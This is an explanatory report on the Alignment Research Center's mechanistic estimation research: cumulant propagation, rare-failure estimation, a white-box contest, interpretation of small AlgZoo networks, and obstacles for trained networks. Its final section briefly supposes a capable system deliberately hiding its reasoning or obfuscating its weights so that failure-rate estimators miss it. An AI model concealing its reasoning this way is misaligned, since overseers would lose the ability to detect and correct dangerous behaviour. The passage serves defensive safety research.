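The algorithm solves this with power cumulants, which are cumulants of powers of the outputs. A variance is E[φ(Z)²] − E[φ(Z)]², so the algorithm treats φ² as a second activation function with its own Hermite coefficients. When the input Z is Gaussian, the first coefficient is exactly E[φ(Z)²], which gives the correct variance. The same method works for a third-order cumulant that contains one neuron twice and another once.

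The other adjustment applies when K is odd. Most cumulants of order K + 1 are small enough to ignore, but those in which every neuron appears an even number of times are too large to ignore. The next weight matrix also multiplies these by squared weights, which are never negative, so their effects add up instead of cancelling. The algorithm only has to track their total, called the full trace. For K = 1, this is the sum of the neurons' variances. For K = 3, it is the sum of κ(Xᵢ, Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xⱼ) over all i and j.

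When the researchers removed both adjustments, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider, and the algorithm could no longer compete with sampling. The Alignment Research Center says it found these details only after it set out to outperform sampling. The general idea of cumulant propagation was already in the 2022 paper on the presumption of independence.

### A cheaper way to store cumulants

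For a network of width n, a full table of third-order cumulants has n³ entries, or about 17 million when n = 256. But the formula for new third-order cumulants contains only products of covariances, such as c₁₂c₂₃, so a few n × n tables are enough to reconstruct the full table. The algorithm can apply the next weight matrix to each of these smaller tables, which takes about n³ operations instead of n⁴.

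This factorised version gives the same estimates as the basic one and reduces the time for order K from about nᴷ⁺¹ to about nᴷ when K is at least 3. However, its running time grows with the square of the number of layers, because each layer creates new terms while the old ones still have to pass through all the remaining layers. For four hidden layers of width 256, the third-order estimate takes roughly 57 billion operations in the basic version and 11 billion in the factorised one.

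### The two theorems

Both theorems fix the number of hidden layers and let the width n grow. The activation functions must be polynomials. The tolerance ε may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n, so that the necessary order K stays bounded. Under these conditions:

- Theorem 5.1 guarantees a mean squared error of at most a constant multiple of ε² in time at most a constant multiple of n²/ε². This matches sampling.
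- Theorem 5.2 reduces the time to a constant multiple of n/ε², provided that ε² is at most a constant multiple of 1/n². This beats sampling by a factor of n.

The constants can depend on the number of layers and the activation functions. Theorem 5.1 uses the basic version of the algorithm, and Theorem 5.2 uses the factorised version.

The proof first shows by induction over the layers that the true cumulants shrink with width as expected. It then shows that the terms dropped at each activation step are small and that the errors from dropping them stay small through the remaining layers. The mean squared error at order K is about 1/nᴷ, so the algorithm uses the smallest K for which 1/nᴷ ≤ ε².

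Suppose n = 256 and the tolerance equals the error of 65,536 random runs, so that ε² = 1/n². Ignoring constants and depth, K = 2 is enough and takes n³ operations, or about 17 million. Sampling takes 65,536 runs of n² operations each, or about 4.3 billion in total. A slightly stricter tolerance requires K = 3. The basic version of the algorithm then needs n⁴ operations, about as many as sampling, while the factorised version still needs about 17 million. The theorems have to cover this worst case, just after K increases, so the advantage can be larger than they guarantee.

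The theorems require polynomial activation functions, so they don't cover the ReLU networks used in most of the experiments. The researchers believe they could extend both results to general activation functions with more work. The theorems also give no guarantee at any particular width, because they don't specify the constants.

Most importantly for safety, the mean squared error is an average over random weights. If it equals ε², at most 1% of networks can have an error above 10ε, but the algorithm doesn't identify which ones. Unlike a compact proof, it gives no error bound for an individual network.

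### Tests at width 256

The researchers tested the algorithm on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. They compared its estimates with averages over 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random runs and measured computation by counting arithmetic operations. For each setting, they averaged the squared error over all outputs and five random draws of the weights.

At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorised algorithm's mean squared error was about 1,000 times lower than sampling's for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, it was about 10 to 100 times lower. The best versions of the algorithm beat sampling with four layers at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, but with eight layers they did worse than sampling when K reached 4.

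The error fell with width as predicted, in proportion to 1/nᴷ. In narrow networks, however, the algorithm did poorly, and raising K could make the estimates worse. The error also grew with depth, at a rate consistent with the researchers' conjecture that it is at most a constant times

(L/n)ᴷ.

Sampling doesn't have this problem. The researchers believe a mechanistic algorithm could avoid it too, but they don't have one. For random networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width, finding a mechanistic algorithm that matches sampling is an open problem.

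Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws do, can be a stronger baseline than ordinary random sampling. In the researchers' tests, it improved on random sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, far less than the algorithm's advantage in shallow networks.

When measured in seconds on the same type of processor, the algorithm generally did worse against sampling than when measured in operations. It still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but the Alignment Research Center says it often lost. One reason is that a small fraction of the operations, written in slow Python code, takes most of the time. The code also repeats work by calculating cumulants such as κ(X, Y, Z) and κ(Y, X, Z) separately, although they are equal. The operation counts leave out this repeated work, so they assume a more efficient program, which nobody has written yet.

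The researchers found similar results for two other activation functions, GELU and tanh. For tanh, they had to add a random constant to each neuron's input, because otherwise every output would average zero by symmetry and the problem would be trivial.

### A test on rare events

The paper also tests low probability estimation. The researchers took networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and replaced the last layer's ReLU with a step function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that this input exceeds 3. They used 205 random seeds and grouped the probabilities into seven ranges, each covering a factor of ten.

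The factorised algorithm with K = 3 used about as much computation as N = 5,695 random runs, so 1/N is about 0.00018. For probabilities 100 times lower than that, around two in a million, its relative error was below 30%, while sampling with N runs would typically have a relative error of about 1,000%. The algorithm outperformed every alternative the researchers tested down to probabilities of roughly two in 100 million, nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N.

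For probabilities below 1/N, the methods ranked as follows, from best to worst:

1. Cumulant propagation with K = 3.
2. Sampling to measure the mean, variance and third cumulant of each neuron's input, followed by the same Hermite calculation for the step function.
3. Sampling to measure only the mean and variance, followed by a Gaussian estimate of the tail.
4. An estimate of zero.
5. Counting how often the threshold is exceeded in the random runs.

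The method that measures three cumulants by sampling uses the same final step as the algorithm, so the difference between the two must come from how accurately they calculate the cumulants. Replacing the sampled mean and variance in the Gaussian method with values from cumulant propagation made little difference, because most of that method's error comes from ignoring the higher cumulants.

A small calculation shows why the third cumulant matters so much in the tail. For an input with mean 0 and variance 1, the probability of exceeding a threshold t is approximately

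Q(t) + κ₃(t² − 1)φ(t)/6,

where Q(t) is the probability for a Gaussian and φ(t) is the height of the bell curve at t. If t = 3 and κ₃ = 0.1, the correction raises the estimate from 0.00135 to 0.00194, an increase of 44%. If t = 5, the correction is about twice as large as the Gaussian probability itself. With κ₃ = −0.1, the estimated probability would then be negative. The expansion must therefore fail far enough into the tail unless K increases. In the experiment, no method did significantly better than zero at the lowest probabilities.

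The theorems don't cover this experiment, because a step function is not a polynomial. They also bound only the absolute error, so an estimate of zero can satisfy the bound when the event is rare. With K = 3 and n = 256, a mean squared error of 1/n³ corresponds to a typical error of about 0.00024, over 100 times a probability of two in a million. The evidence for the 30% relative error is therefore entirely experimental.

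The list of alternatives also leaves out importance sampling, which had the lowest error in the main comparison on small language models. An importance sampler with Gaussian inputs and access to the weights might do well here too. The experiment shows that the algorithm can estimate probabilities far below 1/N, but it doesn't show that the algorithm is the best way to do so.

### Training on the estimate

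Cumulant propagation produces an estimate that varies smoothly with the weights, so a developer can lower the estimate by adjusting the weights with gradient descent. This is called mechanistic training, and the Alignment Research Center hopes it will eventually make rare, dangerous behaviour less likely. The researchers tried it on distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to copy another (the teacher).

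The teacher was a random network with hidden layers of width 16, and the student's hidden layers had width 8. Both had four hidden layers, 16 inputs and 16 outputs. For a teacher output A and the corresponding student output B, the loss is

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

The researchers estimated every term at once by treating the two networks as a single network with separate halves that receive the same input. They used K = 2, which works reasonably well even at width 8. For comparison, they trained another student in the ordinary way, on batches of 36 random inputs, which takes about as much computation per step.

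After 256 steps, both students had learned to imitate the teacher to some extent, but mechanistic distillation was slightly less efficient. The researchers suggest two reasons. First, the algorithm is reliable only for random weights, and the student's weights become less random as it learns. Second, the mechanistic estimate can be wrong in the same direction at every step, whereas the errors in a sampled loss change direction from step to step and partly cancel over many steps.

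In 2022, Fischer and colleagues had already used this type of estimate, computed by covariance propagation, to train small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. None of these experiments tests whether mechanistic training makes a rare failure less common.

### A public contest

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center and AIcrowd, a platform for technical competitions, launched the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activations in the network's last layer within a fixed budget of operations. They may use any method, including sampling. In its announcement, ARC acknowledged that its methods "break down as the depth grows" but strongly expected the best possible algorithms to use no sampling.

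The results so far depend heavily on the shape of the network:

| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Layers divided by width | What did well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | Apparently third-order cumulant propagation with learned corrections |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | Mostly variations of sampling |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | Cumulant propagation, in the most detailed published entry |

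AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* describes the Phase 1 methods. The organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to help methods like cumulant propagation compete. This is consistent with the conjecture that the error grows as (L/n)ᴷ. For K = 3, this change in shape would reduce the error by a factor of 512.

*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, explains that estimates went wrong in the deeper networks because errors in the estimated means pass from one layer to the next at almost full strength and build up over 32 layers. In one test, propagating only means and variances gave a squared error about 40 times larger than ordinary sampling did. Adding third-order cumulants reduced the error by a factor of 46 with four layers, but by a factor of only 1.3 with 32. The fourth-order version ran out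 of memory even with 122 gigabytes.

In a ReLU network without constant terms, doubling the input doubles the output, so the effect of the input's length is known and only its direction has to be sampled. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used this property. It ran the network on a fixed, very evenly spread set of directions and scored 4.2 times better than the contest's sampling reference. The method still assumes that the network behaves similarly in the directions between the chosen ones, so it isn't a mechanistic estimate. The top entries had far lower errors, but the survey doesn't cover them because nothing about them had been published.

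In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo describes a Phase 2 entry that ranked about tenth on the public leaderboard in September. It uses factorised third-order cumulants and an approximation to part of the fourth order. The paper's own third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the permitted budget, so 504aldo compressed the terms from earlier layers, which tend to become simpler as they pass through the network. The entry scored about 200 times better than the contestant's estimate for pure sampling. Keeping only the terms from the last four layers made the squared error about 50 times larger, so departures from a Gaussian that arise early in the network still affect the final averages.

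These figures are the contestant's own. An AI model wrote all the code under the contestant's direction, and a few of the constants were fitted to eight of the public networks. The leading teams achieved lower errors with less compute, but had not published their methods.

The contest has no final result yet. Phase 2 submissions close on 17 October 2026, and a participant on the contest forum says the winners will be announced on 15 November. The AIcrowd rules base the ranking on networks that contestants have not seen, so the order on the public leaderboard may change.

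## How well are tiny trained networks understood?

By their own standard, researchers at the Alignment Research Center fully understand a trained network with 10 parameters, and probably one with 32. In a network with 432 parameters, they worked out what several neurons compute but couldn't use this to estimate the network's accuracy in a way that was competitive with sampling. All three networks solve the same task, and the Center published them in January 2026 with AlgZoo, its collection of small trained networks.

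### The task and the network

AlgZoo contains four families of networks, each trained on a different task. The Center has spent the longest on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence of independent standard Gaussians. For the sequence 0.5, 1.2, 0.3, 0.9, the answer is the fourth position.

The networks are recurrent, which means that they read one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step. A network with d neurons reads the numbers x₀, … , xₙ₋₁ as follows:

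h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W hₜ + u xₜ), for t = 0, … , n − 1

logits = V hₙ

Here hₜ is the list of the d neurons' activations after t numbers, u holds the d weights from the input to the neurons, W is the d × d table of weights between neurons, and V is the n × d table of output weights. The network's answer is the position with the highest logit. The network has d + d² + nd parameters, which is 10 for two neurons and two numbers, 32 for four neurons and three numbers, and 432 for sixteen neurons and ten numbers.

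In its post on AlgZoo, the Center treats an explanation of such a network as a mechanistic estimate of how well the network performs. A very crude estimate, available before any analysis, is that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time. The Center judges better estimates either by comparing their squared error with that of sampling for the same compute, or by surprise accounting, which counts in bits how much remains unexplained.

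### Ten parameters

The smallest of the three networks takes two numbers as input, x and then y. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one, so the network should choose the second position when x > y and the first when y > x. Let Δ be the second logit minus the first. The network is correct if Δ is positive when x > y and negative when y > x.

Multiplying a neuron's activation by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant changes nothing, once its incoming weights are adjusted to match. The researchers used this freedom to make the input weights exactly +1 and −1. The weights between the neurons then have the form

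W = (−a, b; c, −e),

where a and e are at most 1, and b and c are at least 1. When x is positive, only the first neuron is active after the first step, with activation x. After the second step, the two activations are

A = ReLU(y − ax) and B = ReLU(cx − y).

The signs of the output weights imply that Δ = βB − αA for two positive constants α and β. For positive x, this gives three cases:

| Range of y | Active neurons | Δ | Correct? |
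|---|---|---|---|
| y above cx | A only | αax − αy | Always |
| y between ax and cx | A and B | (αa + βc)x − (α + β)y | Almost always |
| y below ax | B only | βcx − βy | Always |

In the top row, y is larger than x because c is at least 1. Δ is negative there, as it should be. In the bottom row, y is smaller than x and Δ is positive. The line y = x runs through the middle range. The network's answer changes exactly on that line only if the coefficients αa + βc and α + β are equal. Negative values of x give three similar cases, with b and e in place of a and c.

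In the trained network, the two coefficients in each middle range agree to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The answer therefore changes on a line y = (1 + δ)x, where δ is about 1/2,048 in size. The angle between this line and y = x is about δ/2 radians. There is one such wedge for positive x and one for negative x, so together they cover an angle of about δ. Pairs of independent Gaussians are equally likely to point in every direction, which gives an error rate of

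δ/2π ≈ 1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000.

The measured error rate is very close to this estimate. The calculation takes a few operations, whereas sampling would need about 1.3 million runs to measure the rate to within 10%. Using the exact coefficients instead of the rounded figure of 2,048 would make the estimate exact, apart from the computer's rounding errors.

The analysis also shows which inputs cause the failures. The network is wrong only when the two numbers differ by less than about 0.05%, and one can recalculate the failure rate for any other input distribution. If the inputs were two different whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, for instance, they would never be close enough to cause a mistake.

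It also shows how to build a perfect network by hand. If a, b, c and e are all 1 and each output weight is +1 or −1, with the same sign as before, then Δ = 2(x − y) and the network is always right.

### Forty bits of surprise

The Center counts the surprise of this explanation as follows:

- The signs of the ten parameters, and whether each of the four entries of W is larger or smaller than 1 in size, cost 14 bits.
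- Checking which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer ranges costs 4 bits.
- The near-equality of the coefficients in the two middle ranges costs 11 bits each, or 22 bits, because two unrelated numbers would agree to one part in 2¹¹ with a probability of roughly 1 in 2¹¹.

Rescaling the neurons adds no bits, because it works for any weights. The calculation is nearly exact, so the error rate is no longer surprising, and the total is about 40 bits. This may be slightly too high, because the ratio of the two coefficients in each outer range is a, b, c or e, and the first step has already compared these with 1. Without the repetition, the total would be 36 bits.

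The Center claims full understanding when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the network. If training in effect picks the best of 2⁴⁰ candidates, we should expect to find a property that only one candidate in 2⁴⁰ would have by chance, so nothing is left to explain. Nobody knows the exact number of bits for this network, but the researchers call 40 plausible because training probably had to make the coefficients in the middle ranges almost equal.

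### Why checking every case stops working

This explanation is close to brute force. It works by dividing the inputs into six regions and checking them one by one. Within each region, the network is a linear function. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

As the next number in a sequence rises from very negative to very positive, the total input to each neuron crosses zero at most once. With d neurons, there can be up to d + 1 combinations of active and inactive neurons for a single history of earlier numbers. The first number allows only two, because all the activations start at zero. Following one history from each combination therefore gives up to

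2 × (d + 1)ⁿ⁻¹

regions, and other histories can add more. The formula gives 6 for the ten-parameter network, 50 for the network with 32 parameters, and about 240 billion for the one with 432.

Checking all of the roughly 240 billion regions would take far longer than 10,000 random runs. It would also be a poor explanation in terms of surprise, because at one bit per region it would total about 240 billion bits, while the network's 432 parameters, stored in the usual 32 bits each, contain fewer than 14,000. Training can't have used more bits of optimisation to select the network than its weights contain.

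The 32-parameter network finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. It is already deep enough that the Center would not accept a purely brute-force explanation. The researchers noticed that the network behaves almost identically across some groups of regions, and used these approximate symmetries to reduce the number of separate checks. They produced two estimates of the accuracy, which rely on different symmetries and so use different amounts of computation. They measured the squared error by adding noise to the weights and averaging over the resulting networks.

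They report that this is roughly as efficient as sampling. They also think they "more-or-less" fully understand the network, but are less sure than with the smaller one. Their analysis again led to a better network built by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

### Running maxima in the 432-parameter network

The largest of the three networks finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Since brute force was out of the question, the researchers looked for neurons with a recognisable function. They found five, numbered 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, which receive almost no input from the other eleven. After rescaling and rounding, their weights give these rules for reading a new number x:

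- new neuron 2 = old 2 + old 4
- new neuron 4 = ReLU(x − old 2 − old 4)
- new neuron 6 = ReLU(old 2 − x)
- new neuron 7 = ReLU(old 2 + old 4 − x)
- new neuron 1 = ReLU(old 2 + old 4 + old 6 − old 7 − x)

Let s be the sum of neurons 2 and 4. After a new number, neuron 2 equals the old s and neuron 4 equals ReLU(x − s). Since ReLU(x − s) = max(x, s) − s, the new sum is

s + max(x, s) − s = max(x, s).

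The sum starts at zero, so it equals the largest number so far, or zero if all are negative. Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the latest number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it.

By the same identity, neuron 7 is the maximum of all the numbers so far, minus the latest one. Neuron 6 is similar, but its maximum leaves out the number before the latest. The maximum in neuron 1 leaves out the number before that. The table shows the activations for the sequence 0.5, 1.2, 0.3, 0.9:

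| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

In the last row, neuron 1 is zero because its maximum excludes 1.2, and the largest remaining number, 0.9, is also the latest.

The maximum of all the numbers except one is useful for this task. It equals the overall maximum unless the omitted number is the largest, in which case it equals the second-largest. The ten such maxima therefore determine the position of the largest number and the value of the second-largest. The researchers built a network by hand that computes all ten with 22 neurons and is 99% accurate. Because the running maximum starts at zero, these features can't represent a negative second-largest number. Fewer than two of ten Gaussian numbers are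 positive about 1.1% of the time, which may explain most of the remaining errors.

### Why the features did not give the accuracy

If someone used the handcrafted network to explain the trained one and predicted an accuracy of 99%, the prediction would be off by 3.7 percentage points. Estimating the accuracy by sampling gives a typical error of that size after only 33 runs, which take about 95,000 multiplications in total.

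The handcrafted network solves the task, but most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in it. The researchers explained five of the trained network's sixteen neurons. Most of the other eleven have dense connections, so the researchers could not isolate them in the same way. The rules for the five explained neurons are also approximate, and the researchers did not work out the effect of the rounding, which matters more for the more complicated neurons.

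These gaps matter because the task is to predict the network's mistakes as well as its successes. The running maxima help explain why the network is usually right. To explain why it fails on 4.7% of sequences rather than 1% or 10%, an estimator has to account for the rounding errors and the eleven other neurons. The researchers expect that a good estimate would have to combine, mostly automatically, features like these with the symmetry-based checks they used on the smaller networks.

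### The open challenge

The Center has challenged other researchers to design a mechanistic method that estimates the 432-parameter network's accuracy as well as random sampling does with the same compute. With 10,000 runs, which take about 29 million multiplications in total, sampling is typically accurate to within 0.2 percentage points. The Center would consider success on most of the larger AlgZoo networks "a major research breakthrough".

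The score is the average squared error over many networks, because a single estimate could be close by luck, and a program that always returned 95.3% would be perfect on this one network. The simplest way to get more networks is to copy the original many times and add enough noise to each copy's weights to change its accuracy significantly. Retraining the network from different random seeds is better but takes more compute. AlgZoo also includes five more networks with the same architecture, and a good method should work on those too.

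Averaging does not prevent every shortcut. Hilton explains that contests on trained networks are hard to design because contestants could use a lot of computation beforehand to fit a formula that predicts a network's output from its weights. Such a formula would be much harder for a mechanistic method to beat, but it would be fitted to other networks and would not explain the one being tested. The same shortcut might work on noisy copies, so the challenge still relies on people to judge whether a method is mechanistic.

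### Attempts by readers

At least two readers tried to interpret the 432-parameter network after its publication. In the online discussion of the Center's AlgZoo post, one of them fitted a formula to the total input that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the other neurons:

a·M + b·max(S, 0),

where M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest, and the coefficients a and b depend on how long ago the largest number appeared. The formula explains 99.2% of the variance in these values, though closer to 95% in some subsets. It agrees with the Center's analysis. In a maximum that leaves out one number, a is 1 and b is 0, unless the missing number is the largest, in which case a is 0 and b is 1.

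The reader could only partly explain how the weights produce this pattern and had not examined most of the other neurons. The formula also did not explain how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

Keane, the other reader, concentrated on the position. He found that the activations follow a spiral as more numbers arrive, with the angle recording the position, and that the output weights convert this angle to logits. A shift about a quarter as large distinguishes sequences in which the largest number comes first from those in which the second-largest does. Removing almost any neuron greatly reduced the accuracy, which suggests that an explanation has to cover the eleven difficult ones.

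Keane also replaced every number except the two largest with zero. This made the spiral much easier to see, but it also raised the network's accuracy to 100%, so the failures on ordinary sequences must involve the eight smaller numbers. Someone who understood perfectly how the network handles two numbers on their own would wrongly predict an error rate of zero on ordinary sequences.

Hilton asked whether Keane could turn his argument into an estimate of accuracy, and noted that he would have to deduce the correlations from the weights instead of observing them in runs. Keane then worked out which neurons stay active after a large number arrives. Each step is linear when the set of active neurons is fixed, so he could combine all the later steps into one matrix for each pair of positions. Three directions account for 94–98% of the variation in the logits when the largest number comes first,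 and a single direction accounts for 87–93% when it comes second. Keane was unsure whether this was what Hilton had asked for. His analysis describes how the network handles two numbers, but it still doesn't estimate how often the network fails on ten.

In a later comment, Hilton could not recall any other specific effort on these models in the previous six months. He called the readers' progress "fairly marginal" and said the challenge was not much closer to being solved. He did not count the Center's other research, which might eventually help. In May 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* still listed trained networks as a key challenge for mechanistic estimation.

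### Is accuracy a fair test of understanding?

Many interpretability researchers want explanations that give people insight. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* tests for this by releasing small trained networks, such as one that counts how many different symbols appear in a sequence of ten, and asking people to work out the algorithm. By that standard, the running maxima are a clear partial success, because anyone can check the rules for the five neurons by hand and learn from them without an estimate of accuracy.

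Another possible test is to write the weights without training. *Challenge hand coding weights for efficient sequence* studies small networks that memorise facts and poses the challenge of finding weights that match the trained ones, by hand or by any method other than gradient descent. The handcrafted AlgZoo networks do well on this kind of test, since each is more accurate than the trained network for the same task. But the one for ten numbers uses 22 neurons instead of 16, and mostly works in a way that nobody has matched to the trained network. Its success shows that people understand a way to solve the task, but not that they understand how the trained network solves it.

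An earlier challenge, set by Stephen Casper, shows the same difference in reverse. Contestants had to find the function used to label a network's training data, and the network's mechanism. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* explained the mechanism but did not find the function, and argued that the network had never learned it. If so, a correct explanation of the network had to describe something other than the labelling function.

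The argument for the Center's standard is that it tests whether an explanation describes the actual network, including its mistakes. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano compares it with the standard in physics and mathematics, where people eventually understand a surprising result well enough to calculate it from its causes and roughly match experiment. He notes that anyone can measure how often a language model such as GPT-5.6 solves simple mathematics problems, but nobody can derive that rate from how the model works.

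The standard is also very demanding for small networks, because sampling them takes so little computation. An ordinary computer can perform the 29 million multiplications for 10,000 runs in well under a second, while a partial explanation that took people weeks to find may be no more accurate than an estimate from 33 runs. Unlike a measured accuracy, though, such an explanation may suggest which inputs are likely to cause mistakes, or which weights to change. Failing the Center's test therefore doesn't show that an explanation is wrong or useless.

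The test is appropriate for estimating failure rates, however, because an explanation that covers only the network's successes can be correct and still give no information about how often the network fails. The Center calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability", and says it cares more about applications such as low probability estimation than about understanding for its own sake.

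## What stands between these results and trained networks?

The estimator for wide random networks relies on every weight being an independent random draw. Training makes the weights depend on each other and on the training data. To estimate how often a trained network fails, an algorithm would have to find the structure that training has created, using a feasible amount of computation. It would also have to handle inputs that don't come from a formula. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a proposal for each of these problems, but none works yet on networks of practical size. ARC's newest blog post, Winer's overview of the research, contains no new result on trained networks.

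### Correlations that training creates

Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because their high-order cumulants are small enough to ignore. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that particular high-order cumulants can become much more important in a trained network.

Suppose X and Y are independent and each equals 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Z = XY. All three have mean zero and every pair is uncorrelated, but the product XYZ is always 1. Take a neuron that is active only when X + Y + Z exceeds 2, which requires all three to be 1. The neuron is active a quarter of the time. If Z were −XY instead, it would never be active. Covariance propagation estimates 12.4% in both cases, because it treats the sum as a Gaussian with variance 3.

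Tracking third-order cumulants would fix this example. But training could also make ten neurons dependent even though any nine of them are independent. A layer of 256 neurons contains about 3 × 10¹⁷ groups of ten, which is far too many to track, but specifying one group takes only 80 bits. The Center therefore suspects that the estimator needs advice about which high-order cumulants matter.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* suggests dividing a trained network's weights into a structured component, which training selected because it reduces the loss, and a random component. The idea comes from Terence Tao's work on structure and randomness in mathematics. The heuristic argument about twin primes uses the same division, with divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and so on as the structure and everything else about the primes treated as random. For a network,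 the advice would describe the structured component, and a method like cumulant propagation would handle the random one. The paper leaves the details to future work.

### Networks with a trained second layer

The Center has made the most progress on a case that is half random and half trained, which Neyman and his colleagues describe in *Competing with sampling*. The network has n₀ inputs, a very wide hidden layer of n₁ neurons, and one output. The first-layer weights wᵢ stay random, and gradient descent trains only the second-layer weights vᵢ. Before the final activation function, the output is

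f(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ φ(wᵢ·x).

The estimator has to match sampling for every choice of the weights vᵢ, on average over the random first layer. A second task is to produce the advice from a complete record of training, in time proportional to the record's length.

The researchers do not expect cumulant propagation to work here. If the vᵢ were random, f would be a sum of many small, unrelated terms and therefore close to Gaussian. But well-chosen weights can make the terms combine into a complicated function, whose largest cumulants may be of high order. For example, suppose f is close to z³ − 3z, where z is one of the inputs, and the final activation function is a ReLU. Then f has mean 0 and variance 6. A Gaussian with this mean and variance would give an average output of 0.977, but the true average is 0.755.

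The alternative is to calculate the cumulants of f from a polynomial approximation to it. With a single input z and

f = c₀ + c₁z + c₂(z² − 1),

the mean is c₀, the variance is c₁² + 2c₂², and the third cumulant is 6c₁²c₂ + 8c₂³. With n₀ inputs, each coefficient becomes a table. The coefficients of degree d form a table with d indices, and the products in these formulas become products of tables, summed over the indices they share. Each cumulant of f is then an infinite sum of such products.

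The estimator receives the tables as advice. They fit within the limit on the advice's length if the estimator is compared with fewer than n₁ random runs, which means fewer than a million runs for a hidden layer of a million neurons. The researchers believe that an algorithm can learn the tables during training. This is plausible because f is linear in the trained weights, so the coefficients change in a simple way when the weights do.

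The unsolved part is adding up the products. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the algorithm has enough time to do this by brute force. If the layer is only large, the algorithm has to identify and skip negligible products. In November 2025, the researchers reported substantial progress on this but no complete solution. They also warned that the finished algorithm might be so complicated that it runs more slowly than sampling, although it could do better on typical weights than on the worst ones.

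Even a complete solution would cover only a narrow case, because in most applications training also changes the first layer and the network has many more layers. The researchers list trained first layers and deeper networks as directions for later work, along with hidden layers of about the same size as the input.

### Finding the structure

The researchers know what the advice should contain for two-layer networks but not for deeper ones, where they need a general way to find and describe structure.

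The Center hopes to update the advice after every gradient step, and compares each update to the inductive step of a proof by induction. One gradient step changes the weights only slightly, so a small correction to the advice might be enough. Recording each relationship as it forms would also avoid a search through 3 × 10¹⁷ groups of neurons afterwards. Nobody has yet found a rule for making these updates.

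Winer's idea of advice as compression draws on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string of bits. A short program can print a million zeros, so their complexity is very low, while a million random bits have a complexity of about a million because no program much shorter than the bits themselves can print them.

Sophistication measures structure better than complexity does, since random bits have the highest complexity but no structure. A string's sophistication is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string looks like a random member. Suppose a string of a million bits consists of 500,000 random bits, each written twice. Its complexity is about 500,000, but its sophistication is tiny, because "every bit appears twice" describes all of its structure.

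For a network, the set would be the family from which the trained weights look like a random draw. No algorithm can compute complexity or sophistication in general, but versions that limit the program's running time are computable.

*Competing with sampling* sketches how an estimator could use compression. It calls a program efficiently compressible if a much shorter program can reconstruct it quickly and then run it. The approach has two steps:

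1. Find an estimator that needs no advice and works for every program that is not efficiently compressible.
2. For any other program, supply its compressed version as the advice. The estimator checks that this version is valid and then analyses it instead of the original.

The 30 identical half-spaces in 10,000 dimensions show why this might help. Written out, they take 300,000 numbers, and the estimator for random half-spaces gives 2% instead of the correct 50%. The compressed version is one vector of 10,000 numbers with an instruction to repeat it 30 times. It contains only one random half-space, so an estimator that works on incompressible programs should give 50%.

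The Center no longer thinks the approach works quite as stated. A network might begin by applying a one-way function, such as a hash, to its own weights. Such a function is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Someone could try billions of random sets of weights until the hash began with 30 zeros. The chosen weights would have no shorter description that a program could expand quickly, but the hash would have an obvious pattern, and the rest of the network might depend on that pattern. The advice would then need to compress the hash instead of the weights.

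Winer calls many of these ideas half-baked because they lack a fully understood example. The trained network with 432 parameters would be such an example if the Center could explain it.

### Why inspecting the finished weights may not be enough

Even with a perfect theory of what to look for, someone who has only a network's finished weights may be unable to find the structure in them. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble programs using indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart. A neural network is also a program, so in principle someone could obfuscate its weights.

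Suppose a network misbehaves only when three independent neurons are all active, and each is active on one input in 1,000. Anyone who finds these neurons can estimate the failure rate at one in a billion. Obfuscation might leave no recognisable neurons to find. An estimator would then have to rely on running the network, and 10,000 runs would almost certainly show no failures.

Nobody has shown that ordinary training obfuscates a network in this way. But the Center wants a method that works even in the worst case, such as when a capable system deliberately hides its reasoning. It proposes watching the training and adding whatever the network learns at each step to the advice, before anything can conceal it.

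Winer gives the example of a network that learns that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but destroy the ozone layer. If the advice contains the same fact, the estimator can count a plan to use these chemicals as a catastrophe even if no human knows of the danger. Winer agrees, "very loosely", that this amounts to training a second model that is honest by design. He expects developers would use this second model to correct the ordinary network, which they would then deploy.

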